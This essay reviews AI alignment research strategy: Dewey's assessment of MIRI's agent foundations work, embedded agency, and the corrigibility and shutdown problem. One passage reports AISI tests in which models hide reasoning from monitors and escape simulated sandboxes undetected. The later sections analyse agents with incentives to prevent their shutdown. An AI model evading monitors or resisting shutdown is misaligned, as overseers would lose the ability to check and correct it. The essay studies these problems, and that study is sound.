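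Dewey may also have been judging a stronger claim than MIRI was making. Some of the arguments for HRAD that Rice and Manheim list depend on a theory precise enough to build an agent or to predict any agent, but two are weaker. The work might be incidentally useful, or it might reduce confusion that would otherwise make alignment hopeless. They read Dewey as attacking the arguments that need a precise theory, and they found no MIRI researcher who had promised a theory that could predict any agent. Reducing confusion could help even without a precise theory. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, countered that an imprecise theory is little use for alignment because too many steps separate it from a real system.

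### The rival approach

Dewey's favoured alternative, learning to reason from humans, drew heavily on Christiano's writing. Developers would train a system directly to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. A very harmful decision could then result only from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system would also notice unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting in them.

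Christiano was partly answering the claim that small mistakes are catastrophic. He argued that a system needs only a vague idea of what people want to realize that they don't want it to kill them. In his view, a system that starts out roughly right will ask questions and avoid manipulating anyone, and that behaviour will correct the remaining errors. Dewey also thought that the approach suited existing AI research, and would have been very surprised if it did not apply to early advanced systems.

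Wei Dai, who had stopped his own work on decision theory partly because he feared it could speed up AI more than it helped safety, thought the comparison was premature. MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion, so Christiano's might look better only because fewer people had looked for its flaws. Christiano agreed with the basic point but said his approach was easier to criticize usefully because he was already writing code for it. He added that MIRI would also face many of his problems, which he thought was a reason to work on those before decision theory. For example, logical inductors can go wrong in unfamiliar situations much as trained networks can. Dewey replied to Dai that he found the arguments for Christiano's work more solid, even allowing for the difference in scrutiny.

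Dai's more specific objection was that if people reject a dangerous but effective way of reasoning, a system that obeys them may lose to a competitor that doesn't. For the approach to succeed, developers have to make approved reasoning about as effective as any other kind, and Dai didn't think the approach's supporters had shown how.

### What the percentages meant

Dewey gave several figures, and each answers a different question:

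| Estimate | What it is about | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| About 25% | HRAD's theory would apply to advanced AI systems | HRAD produces its descriptions |
| About 20% | HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI in time | HRAD matures, and little other alignment research happens |
| About 10% | HRAD would be very helpful | HRAD matures, and other alignment research continues at a reasonable level |

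Dewey considered 10% the relevant figure for funding decisions. To work out the chance that a grant to MIRI would succeed, one would also have to estimate how likely HRAD was to mature and how much the grant would contribute, and he gave no numbers for either.

He didn't explain exactly how he got from 20% to 10%, but he did put "75%?" next to the claim that other research looked more promising. One can read this as a 75% chance that learning from humans works well enough. If HRAD has a 20% chance of helping when the rival fails, it needs about a 7% chance when the rival succeeds to give 10% overall:

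$$0.25 \times 20\% + 0.75 \times 7\% \approx 10\%$$

On this reading, Dewey thought that the rival's success would make HRAD mostly but not entirely redundant.

Even with an estimate of 10%, Dewey was "excited to support at least some HRAD work". He thought other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a real difference if the work proved valuable. MIRI could also expand with money alone, while most technical safety work needed Open Philanthropy's staff time as well. But he expected most of the benefit of Open Philanthropy's funding to come from bringing new people into the field, and HRAD did less of that. He wanted enough HRAD work to show whether the theory could apply to advanced AI, and to give other researchers a chance to find it and be persuaded. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this, and he was ambivalent about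 funding its growth.

That is a sensible way to fund work that is unlikely to succeed, provided the work produces the evidence. MIRI could have spent years proving good theorems without anyone learning whether they applied to a real system. Dewey had suggested AlphaGo as a test but didn't make that or any similar test a condition of support. One commenter disagreed with him about scale, arguing that a topic with a 10% chance of being instrumental in preventing an existential catastrophe deserves every available researcher.

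### Jessica Taylor's account of the motivation

A few months before the essay, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, wrote a more specific argument for HRAD. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) described it as a follow-up to a post on why MIRI and Christiano were pursuing different research.

Taylor distinguished between two places where reasoning can happen in an AI system. Top-level reasoning is what the designers understand because they wrote it. Subsystem reasoning is whatever that procedure gives rise to, which by default they don't understand. In AlphaGo, the search through possible moves is top-level reasoning, while whatever the trained network does to judge a position is subsystem reasoning. Her argument was about consequentialist reasoning, by which she meant the ability to predict the results of actions and make long plans:

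1. The first AI systems able to take actions that decide humanity's future will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. On the default path of AI development, that reasoning won't be at the top level.
3. So it will be in subsystems that the designers don't understand.
4. Reasoning that arises in this way will probably come with a more or less random goal.
5. So the default path leads to powerful systems with the wrong goals, and to catastrophe.

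HRAD was supposed to find a simple core of good reasoning that designers could put at the top level. Soares feared that developers would build capable AI without it.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had led to her account, was most sceptical about the first premise. He expected early powerful systems to plan only within limited areas, as AlphaGo plans moves but has no model of the physical world. The systems of 2026 plan across a much wider range, so this objection is now weaker. Taylor's second and third premises have held up well, since most of a language model's planning happens inside the network rather than in code that its developers wrote. The conclusion also depends on the fourth premise, which nobody has established. Developers can train models to behave in broadly helpful ways, which is hard to reconcile with goals that are random in any strong sense, though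 it doesn't prove that the goals are right.

Taylor's argument supports studying how AI systems reason, but it gives much less reason to study decision theory or logical uncertainty in particular. She acknowledged that the focus on those topics rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly, and that one could instead study how to train agents that plan with a learned model of the world. A funder that required relevance to machine learning would ask why researchers should focus on those topics.

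### How learning from humans turned out

Dewey was right that the rival approach would apply to advanced AI. Developers now train language models on people's judgements of their answers as well as on human writing. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is close to the series of steps that Dewey had hoped people could check. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading this text can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

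But developers didn't build quite what Dewey described. They reward reasoning models largely for reaching correct answers, and much less for steps that a person would endorse. The written reasoning is useful evidence about how a model reached a decision, but it may omit something that mattered. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called monitoring this reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety.

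By late 2026, AI systems were becoming harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, set out the evidence that December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Jordan Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some of the properties monitors rely on were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

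One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed problems of about six minutes. Outside researchers tested a broader set of tasks in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) and roughly estimated 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that models would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

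This matters for Dewey's argument because he relied on a harmful decision having to pass through steps that people could see and approve. A model that can silently do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics can probably do some planning silently too, although mathematics problems are only a rough guide to planning ability.

AISI also tested what models can do when asked to evade oversight. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach) while a monitor watched only their actions. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of its test runs. Excluding refusals, 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox got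 out without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

The tests show that models are getting better at avoiding monitors, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. Developers have seen the trend too. The Stack reported in September that OpenAI had found a substantial decrease in how well monitors could use GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought. Korbak, by then at OpenAI, said this kind of monitoring was a core part of the company's safety strategy and had "no good substitute now".

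This makes Dai's worry about competition seem more plausible. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down is more capable, and developers have a strong incentive to release it even if people can check less of its reasoning. Taylor's distinction also fits, because written reasoning showed part of the subsystem's reasoning for a few years, and now less of it has to be written down.

Dewey expected that if a lack of basic theory did leave AI exposed to unforeseen problems, some of them would appear early, in systems that weren't yet very dangerous. Alignment researchers would then notice them and might see a need for HRAD. The early problems he expected have appeared. AISI cites recent incidents in which models didn't behave as intended, including one in its own testing. It says that alignment is not solved and concludes that oversight matters more than ever. AISI's *Technical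 primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This definition is a small piece of deconfusion that doesn't use HRAD's theorems or vocabulary.

### The estimate in 2026

Dewey had lowered his estimate for HRAD to 10% because he thought learning from humans would probably be enough, so the monitoring evidence should raise it somewhat. But even if learning from humans failed completely, his estimate would only return to 20%, because his doubts about applying the theory would remain. If monitoring fails, researchers will need another way to understand AI systems, and HRAD is only one candidate.

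The 20% itself should probably fall. Dewey wrote that a large part of his confidence in HRAD's applicability came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the AI of 2017, and that is now less likely. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if his 20% were an even average of 8% if advanced AI uses neural networks and 32% if it doesn't, someone now 95% sure that it will use them would lower the estimate to about 9%. The table combines this change with different opinions of the rival, and still assumes that the rival's success would cut HRAD's chance of helping by two-thirds.

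| Chance that learning from humans is enough | HRAD's chance of helping, with Dewey's 2017 view of applicability | The same, if advanced AI is almost certainly neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 13% | 6% |
| 25% | 17% | 8% |
| 0% | 20% | 9% |

With these numbers, the estimate falls below 10% however badly the rival does. Someone who thinks HRAD would apply to a neural network about as well as to anything else should use the middle column and conclude that Dewey was a little too pessimistic. Dewey's own reasoning supports using the right-hand column, and about 5% to 8% seems a fair revision of his estimate. His argument about neglect still applies at that level. If the kind of test he proposed for AlphaGo succeeded on a language model, that would be a good reason to raise the estimate again.

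## Embedded agency and the defence of idealized problems

In *Embedded Agency* (first published in 2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI surveyed what they thought nobody understood about agents that are part of the world they act on. Most of their questions don't depend on neural networks, so the survey is a hard case for any relevance requirement. People at MIRI and elsewhere have defended this kind of work at length.

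Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He affects it only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. AIXI, the ideal agent whose influence Dewey and Soares disagreed about, is a theory of someone like Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change. Her choices are facts about that world, her head is too small for a full model of it, and she is made of parts that can change or work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant think they understand Alexei and want to understand Emmy equally well. They divide this task into four areas.

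Decision theory is about how Emmy should compare actions when her own choice is part of what she is predicting. It gets harder when someone else can predict her too. In one of their games, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. She may show it to Bob, who then states his probability $p$ that it is high, and she loses $p^2$ dollars. When the card is low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it leaves Bob at 50% and costs her 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose \$1 whenever she draws a high card. That policy costs 50 cents a game on average, so she does better to commit in advance to hiding every card, which costs 25 cents a game.

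Embedded world-models are models small enough to fit inside the agent. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds and rules them out as evidence comes in. If the real world isn't on the list, the reasoner can still predict nearly as well as the best one listed, but its beliefs may oscillate forever and its probabilities may be badly calibrated.

Robust delegation is the problem of building a successor that is more intelligent than its builder but still serves the builder's goals. This problem includes corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it.

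Subsystem alignment is about parts of an agent that pursue goals of their own, and here the survey does discuss machine learning. Developers find it easier to search for a good translation program than to write one. If they search a rich enough space, they may find a program that pursues a goal other than the one they searched for. Testing may not reveal this. Suppose a program must print only 1s because a 0 would be catastrophic. Among all programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, the longest wait for the first 0 grows faster than any computable function of that length. So a tester who can't read the code has no general formula for how many 1s are enough to rule out a later 0.

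### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill, and all it wants is money. It knows its own program and the program that describes its world, which simply pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent works like this:

1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the \$5 I get $x$, and if I take the \$10 I get $y$".
2. On finding a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, take the \$5.
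3. Otherwise, take the \$10.

This looks harmless, since the \$10 really is worth more. Yet if the search goes on for long enough, the agent takes the \$5.

Let $S$ be the statement "if the agent takes the \$5 it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10 it gets \$0". In formal logic, "if X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose $S$ has a proof that the agent can find.
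2. The agent finds it and takes the \$5, because 5 is more than 0.
3. The first half of $S$ is then true, because the agent took the \$5 and got \$5. The second half is also true, because the agent didn't take the \$10.
4. So if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true. The agent can follow this reasoning about its own program, so it can prove that "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true".
5. By a result called Löb's theorem, any system of this kind that can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$.
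6. So the agent proves $S$ and takes the \$5.

With $\square S$ meaning "$S$ is provable", Löb's theorem is

$$\square(\square S \to S) \to \square S$$

The result is surprising because "if it's provable, it's true" sounds like something a reasoner should accept about any statement. The proof uses a sentence $L$ that amounts to "if $L$ is provable, then $S$". Suppose $L$ is provable. The system can then prove "if $L$ is provable, then $S$", and by checking the proof of $L$ it can also prove that $L$ is provable. Together these give it a proof of $S$. Since the system accepts that $S$ is true if provable, it has now shown that if $L$ is provable, then $S$. That statement is $L$ itself, so the system has proved $L$, and $S$ follows.

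Everything the agent proves is true. Once it has taken the \$5, "if it takes the \$10 it gets \$0" is true only because it doesn't take the \$10, and "if it takes the \$10 it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason. The mistake is using this logical "if" to find out what would happen. Probabilities have a similar problem, because an agent that is certain it won't take the \$10 has to divide zero by zero to work out what to expect if it does.

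Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. The agent could look for short proofs first, so that it finds the straightforward proof that \$10 is better before the misleading one. But if someone rewrites the world's program in an equivalent but more complicated form, the straightforward proof gets longer and the misleading one hardly does. Another repair is to leave the agent slightly unsure of its own actions. That avoids dividing by zero, but an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits will expect right turns to go badly for that reason alone.

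Making the agent occasionally try each action at random works better, because it learns from the results. But an action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken habitually. For example, if an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its program, the interviewer might overlook a single random theft but would never hire a program that steals routinely.

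People take the \$10 without this difficulty, and so would a language model. The example shows that a natural definition of "choose the better action" can lead an agent to choose the worse one, even if it knows everything relevant about its world. People evidently have some way of imagining the action they won't take, but nobody has managed to define it formally.

### The case for leaving applications until later

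Demski and Garrabrant present embedded agency as an intellectual puzzle. They don't expect a future AI system to cause a disaster by being bad at imagining alternatives, and they object that always asking for practical impact tempts researchers to rely on shaky premises to make progress. Others have given more specific reasons for not requiring practical impact right away.

Soares's 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach* explains how MIRI chose its problems. MIRI asked what researchers would still be unable to solve if the task were far easier, for instance with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. His example is a computer the size of Jupiter that is supposed to make as much diamond as possible. If the task were instead to get a high score from an indestructible box, he would know how to program it. The computer would treat every program up to some size as a guess about how the box works,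 discard the guesses that don't fit its observations, and choose the actions that the remaining guesses predict will score best.

That method doesn't work for diamond, because the computer receives no score for it from the world. The computer would have to count the carbon atoms in its guesses, but each guess is a program that predicts observations, and nothing in the program is labelled "carbon". More computing power wouldn't help. Soares took this as evidence that a basic concept was missing.

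Soares's main precedent is chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no calculating machine could play it. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by following every legal sequence of moves to its end. The search is finite, as *unbounded analysis* explains, because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. No real computer could finish the search, so Shannon went on to consider weaker methods that a real computer could run. Soares argues that it is a mistake to ask for an application before anyone has a solution that assumes unlimited computing power, because engineers would be trying to approximate something that nobody has described.

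Chess may be an unusually favourable example, though. With unlimited computing power, one could also sort a list by trying every order until one was right. For 20 items there are about 2.4 quintillion orders, and the methods computers use in practice aren't approximations of this search. Solving sorting "in principle" this way would teach someone almost nothing about how to do it. A commenter on the 2015 essay suspected that the diamond problem was misleading in a similar way. If the computer has one complete model of the world, it seems urgent to decide what it should do on discovering that carbon atoms consist of smaller particles. But on this view, a machine with limited resources would switch between several rough models, and its designers would face the different problem of keeping them consistent.

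Soares replied by imagining a programmer from the future who had built an AI that models the world at several levels. He strongly expected that the programmer could explain how it worked, rather than saying "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Developers in 2026 would have to say something close to the latter. They may still need the missing concept to make their systems safe, since they have no reliable way to find a trained network's idea of diamond and make that its goal.

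In MIRI's fictional dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a different reason. The dialogue is set in a world with aeroplanes but neither calculus nor Newton's physics, where a small institute worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there. Its researchers are trying to learn how to fire a cannonball so that it circles an airless, perfectly round Earth forever. A sceptic objects that nobody will launch rockets from cannons. The institute's researcher agrees, but says the sceptic is drawing "much too direct of a line" between the mathematics and future rockets. The researcher argues that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball question easy, so it is alarming that nobody can answer it.

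The answer is to fire the cannonball horizontally at about 7.9 kilometres per second. On this argument, someone who asks how the cannonball work improves rocket designs is assuming that the designs are already nearly right. The researcher also defends the simplification itself, arguing that when people discuss realistic rockets with many vague parts, they can answer any criticism with "my rocket won't do that", and the field never settles anything.

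The analogy works best for people who intend to plot a course in advance. Engineers who can launch a thousand rockets and keep the ones that get closest may reach the Moon without ever solving the cannonball problem, much as people take the \$10 without a theory of choice. Gradient descent is more like this trial and error. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also requires that there won't be a thousand launches with very capable AI. Even someone who accepts this could point out, as *An extended rocket alignment analogy* does, that Newton's mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but far from sufficient. The dialogue's readers also already know that the institute is working on the right question, an advantage no real research programme has. The researcher in the story concedes that it is hard to tell in advance which questions will matter.

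In his 2018 account of deconfusion, Nate Soares says that stating the problem has to come before any application, and he gives an example of his own confusion. AlphaGo reasons about a Go board and not about the whole world, which is one reason nobody has to worry about it taking over. Some alignment problems seem to arise only once a system reasons about the whole world, but Soares couldn't say exactly what that means. It can't require an accurate theory of physics, because hunter-gatherers reasoned about the whole world while believing in forest spirits.

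Soares admitted that outsiders would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly through abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. In the same update, he announced that MIRI would keep the technical details of its newer research private. Each may have been reasonable, but together they left a funder with almost nothing to review except the researchers' reputations.

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) has the most easily checked argument. It begins with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. A Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it made produced tiny useless ones, and when planners rewarded weight instead, it produced huge useless ones. Wentworth thinks some definitions remain good under optimization. He imagines engineers who want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio, so they make sure the leaked signal has zero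 correlation with the secret one.

A small example shows why that isn't enough. Suppose the secret signal $X$ is $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks $X^2$. The correlation between them is zero, but an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows the secret. If the engineers instead require zero mutual information, meaning that seeing the leak doesn't change the probability of any secret value, no eavesdropper can learn anything about $X$ from it. Wentworth calls a definition this robust a True Name, and he wants one for concepts like "goal" and "optimizer".

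Wentworth thinks it is dangerous to ask for applications too early, because a flawed definition can pass every test on weak systems and then fail on a strong one. But to recognize a True Name, he says, researchers should show, both mathematically and by experiment, that systems which meet the definition behave as people expect. This amounts to a relevance requirement that applies once the theorist has a definition to offer. He concedes that people sometimes succeed without a True Name, as when markets and reputations solved the problem of useless nails long before economists had a robust theory of either.

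### Is there an exact theory to find?

All of these arguments depend on there being something exact to discover. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned this assumption in September 2018 and called it "realism about rationality". According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, the realist thinks that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in one line and prove things about it, but biologists have no simple equation for an animal's fitness because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was probably messy too, and pointed out that brains and neural networks are messy.

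Several people replied that biology was a poor choice of example. Suppose half of a beetle population has long legs and leaves three offspring each, while the rest have short legs and leave one. If offspring inherit their parents' legs, the long-legged share will rise from 50% to 75%. Evolutionary theory can't derive the number of offspring from leg length, but it gives a precise prediction once someone has counted the offspring. A theory of agents might work in the same way. The 2025 world-model theorem from Google DeepMind already does, since it uses a measured success rate to set a limit on the error, but it isn't a theory of embedded agents because it keeps the agent separate from its environment.

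Ngo later wrote that he had changed his position dramatically and now held a view very close to the realism he had criticized. His change of mind shouldn't count for much either way, but it means funders can't cite him as a settled opponent of foundational work.

Shah's objection is harder to answer, because it allows that a theory of rationality may exist. He starts from the way engineers build complicated things. A programmer who writes `x + y` in the language Python can rely on getting the sum and never has to think about the machine code underneath. Since this works practically every time, other programmers can build on it, and others again on their work, until they have a search engine. An imprecise theory doesn't support such a tower. It can still be useful one step away, as when doctors infer from natural selection that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. The wiki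 page sets out his argument as three premises:

1. It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Real AI systems are two or more levels above mathematical theories of embedded rationality.
3. Those theories will always be imprecise.

If all three premises are true, the theory won't do much to make real systems safe. Demski agreed that precision was a good way to state the disagreement. The wiki's author guessed that he would reject the third premise, while Soares and Yudkowsky would reject the first.

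In another reply, a commenter questioned whether safety needs precise predictions. In computer security, a good argument relies on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and doesn't need an exact model of the attacker. Shah answered that the assumptions must still be about the system people actually build, and that a theorist working far from machine learning will struggle even to state them. He is more hopeful about imprecise ideas that are directly about trained systems, because those only have to support one step.

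Shah's second premise seems the most useful to a funder, because a proposal can address it. An applicant could list the levels between a theorem and a trained network and say what would have to hold at each. The five-and-ten problem would do badly on this test, because it is about an agent that searches for proofs about its own source code, and a language model doesn't choose its actions that way. Subsystem alignment would do much better, because it mainly concerns what a search over programs might find, and training is such a search.

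### Testing the precedents

Much of the case for idealized problems depends on history. Soares's precedents also include Kolmogorov on probability, Cantor on infinity and Maxwell on electromagnetism. Like the examples he gave Dewey, these are famous successes, and their value as evidence depends on how many similar theories failed. Suppose a historian can name 20 idealized theories that later proved essential. The list would look the same whether scholars had attempted 40 theories of this kind or 2,000, but starting one would have been an excellent bet in the first case and a one-in-a-hundred bet in the second.

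The examples are also selected from cases where understanding came before some practical success. But people built engines before they had thermodynamics, and cannons before they had Newtonian mechanics. A fairer sample would include all the theories that serious researchers were working on at some past date and track what came of each.

Even individual cases are disputed. In the comments on his 2015 essay, Soares said that when Judea Pearl and others formalized probabilistic reasoning, they made obsolete a whole class of the ad hoc rules that expert systems had relied on in the 1970s. A commenter replied that this had happened quickly only in a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that hand-written rules had dominated robotics, vision and speech recognition for decades more, until neural networks replaced most of them.

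Some of the precedents also had more real cases to draw on than embedded agency has. Mathematicians had argued about games of chance for centuries before Kolmogorov, so he could check his axioms against plenty of known answers. Altair's *Agent foundations* compares the field to the theory of computation, whose results eventually no longer had to be checked against the world. That is probably the best precedent, because Turing worked before there were electronic computers. But he began by analysing something familiar, a human clerk calculating with pencil and paper. Agent foundations also has a few clear cases, such as the five-and-ten problem, where everyone agrees that the right answer is \$10.

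Because of the selection problem, the famous cases can't establish how good a bet idealized research is, though this doesn't show that it is a bad one. The cases are better evidence of how long such research can take to lead to a working system. By Soares's own count, it took 46 years to get from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion.

### What became of the programme

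By the end of 2020, MIRI had concluded that the newer research Soares announced in 2018 had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and would try to persuade governments to agree to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. Its agent foundations team left that year, and some members, including Demski, continued the research elsewhere.

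This was a judgement about speed, and one can accept it and still think the questions are good. But speed was always part of the case for impact. In 2018 Soares wanted to resolve enough confusion in time to hand the results to the people who would build advanced AI. A funder could have questioned the weakest part of that plan at the time by asking how long each step would take, without mentioning machine learning.

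Other people have continued the work. *agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* describes Dovetail, a research group that uses foundational mathematics to study the nature of AI agents. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that AIXI really does fail as a model of an embedded agent in the ways people commonly claim. Hutter invented AIXI and now works at Google DeepMind. They focused on a variant that predicts its own actions along with its observations, instead of treating its actions as free choices. The survey's concepts are still in use, but seven years after the survey, researchers were still making its problems precise, which suggests that solutions are some way off.

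Researchers disagree about what this record means for funding. Some argue that funders have already given many newcomers money to try out ideas, that no result has changed the field, and that funders should therefore raise the bar. Some agent foundations researchers instead want different criteria. They would give people at least two years of support with few required results, and judge them by how their thinking develops under an experienced mentor. They would value a good criticism as much as a new proposal, because ruling out half the possibilities is useful in a large search with little progress. They would also shift some decisions from grantmakers to experienced alignment researchers.

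That would suit deconfusion research much better than a ten-page plan, but it would also leave the field to judge itself, which is risky when outsiders can't see the progress. Supporters of deconfusion research still accept some questions about relevance. They want researchers to keep asking what people could do if they understood a topic, and whether there is a way around it if they don't. They also think most existing agent foundations work is unnecessary. But they object to a funder who accepts only answers about machine learning.

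By 2026 some of the doubts came from writers close to the field. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026) describes the field's goal as so remote that no progress seems to bring it closer, but says nobody has shown in a principled way that the goal is impossible. It proposes looking for such a proof, since a failed attempt might reveal a direction researchers had missed.

A related view is that asking agent foundations for "more empirical grounding" is a muddled compromise. On this view, either a self-contained mathematical theory of agency exists and experiments are unnecessary, or no such theory exists and experiments won't rescue the field. But a funder doesn't know which is true. If a theory's definitions keep failing to fit the agents that people can examine, that is a reason to think no such theory exists, and experiments are a cheap way to check whether the definitions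 fit.

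## Corrigibility: from an idealized agent to trained models

Demski and Garrabrant's survey lists corrigibility among the unsolved problems of embedded agency. Researchers first studied it as a puzzle about an idealized agent with an off switch. Since 2024 they have used a method that came out of work on this puzzle to train small agents and language models, so we can check which parts of the theory the experiments depended on.

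### An agent with a shutdown button

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI whose motives nobody is sure of and a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of trouble. This gives the AI a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being destroyed.

Five years later he and three MIRI researchers gave the problem the form that later work uses. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, considered an agent that acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. The agent has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and it picks the action with the highest expected number. The programmers have one function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine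 the two so that the agent will:

1. shut down if someone presses the button
2. have no incentive to prevent a press
3. have no incentive to cause one
4. make sure that any machines or successors it builds also obey the button
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal

The simplest combination uses the normal function if nobody presses the button and the shutdown function if somebody does. Everything then depends on how many points a shutdown is worth. Suppose a robot expects 10 points from its work, and there is a 40% chance that the programmers will press the button. At a cost of one point from its work, the robot can interfere to lower that chance to 10%, or provoke the programmers and raise it to 90%. Its expected scores are:

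| Value of a shutdown | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

If a shutdown is worth 0 points, the robot tries to prevent it. If a shutdown is worth 20 points, the robot tries to cause it, and a robot that can't reach the button might misbehave so that people press it. At 10 points, the robot leaves the button alone, but only while its prospects stay the same. If its work becomes worth 50 points, the robot scores 34 by leaving the button alone and 45.1 by preventing a press, so it tries to prevent one.

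Armstrong's correction, called utility indifference, keeps adjusting the value of a shutdown to match. If the programmers press the button after the agent takes action $a$, the agent gets its shutdown score plus

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a]$$

where $U_N$ is the normal function, $U_S$ is the shutdown function and $E$ means the expected value. The agent now expects exactly as much from a shutdown as from carrying on. In the example, leaving the button alone is worth 10 points and either kind of interference is worth 9, so the robot has no reason to pay for interference. That remains true if its work becomes more valuable.

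Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with this correction chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, so it fails the fourth condition. Suppose the robot is writing control software for heavy machinery. Software that ignores the button leaves the robot's work worth 10 points, while software that obeys takes slightly longer to write and leaves it worth 9.99. The shutdown function gives $-1{,}000$ to a shutdown in which the machinery keeps running and 0 to one in which it stops. The correction adds 1,010 points in the first case and 9.99 in the second. The robot therefore expects 10 points from the disobedient software whether or not anyone presses the button, and 9.99 from the obedient software. It writes the disobedient software to gain 0.01 points, even though the machinery would then keep running after a shutdown.

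The correction can also lead the robot to press its own button. For example, a coin toss might give the robot 10 points for heads and none for tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. The robot could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the robot would expect 10 points if the button isn't pressed, and the correction would give it the same 10 points if it is. The robot therefore builds the arm, even though pressing the button can't change how the coin lands.

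Soares and colleagues thought that better counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem, which would make it another case of the difficulty behind the five-and-ten problem. The heavy machinery problem seemed harder to fix, because compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown is central to the method. They also rejected the more obvious approach of penalizing manipulation, since the agent would look for manipulation that the definition doesn't cover. They suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization.

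### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that most of the difficulty would remain even for agents that don't maximize a utility function. He proved three theorems from much weaker conditions.

According to the first theorem, if an agent thinks at least one step ahead, has reasonably consistent preferences and doesn't care about tampering with the shutdown button for its own sake, it will try to prevent the button from being pressed when it prefers to keep running and try to get it pressed when it prefers to be shut down.

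The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. Thornley's example is an agent that can discover from zero to five facts in either a short or a long run before shutdown. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it has no preference between three facts in a short run and two in a long one. If its preferences are complete, meaning that it can rank any two options or judge them equal, these two must be equal. It must then prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long one. Each short-run outcome can therefore equal at most one long-run outcome, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs are equal, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

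According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to avoid a shutdown later. Suppose an agent prefers 5 points today and 9 tomorrow to 6 points on both days, and prefers 6 points on both days to 6 points today followed by a shutdown. If its preferences are consistent, it must also prefer 5 points today and 9 tomorrow to 6 today and a shutdown, so it will give up a point today to avoid being shut down. Developers want patient agents, because an agent that only cares about the next moment can't do much useful work.

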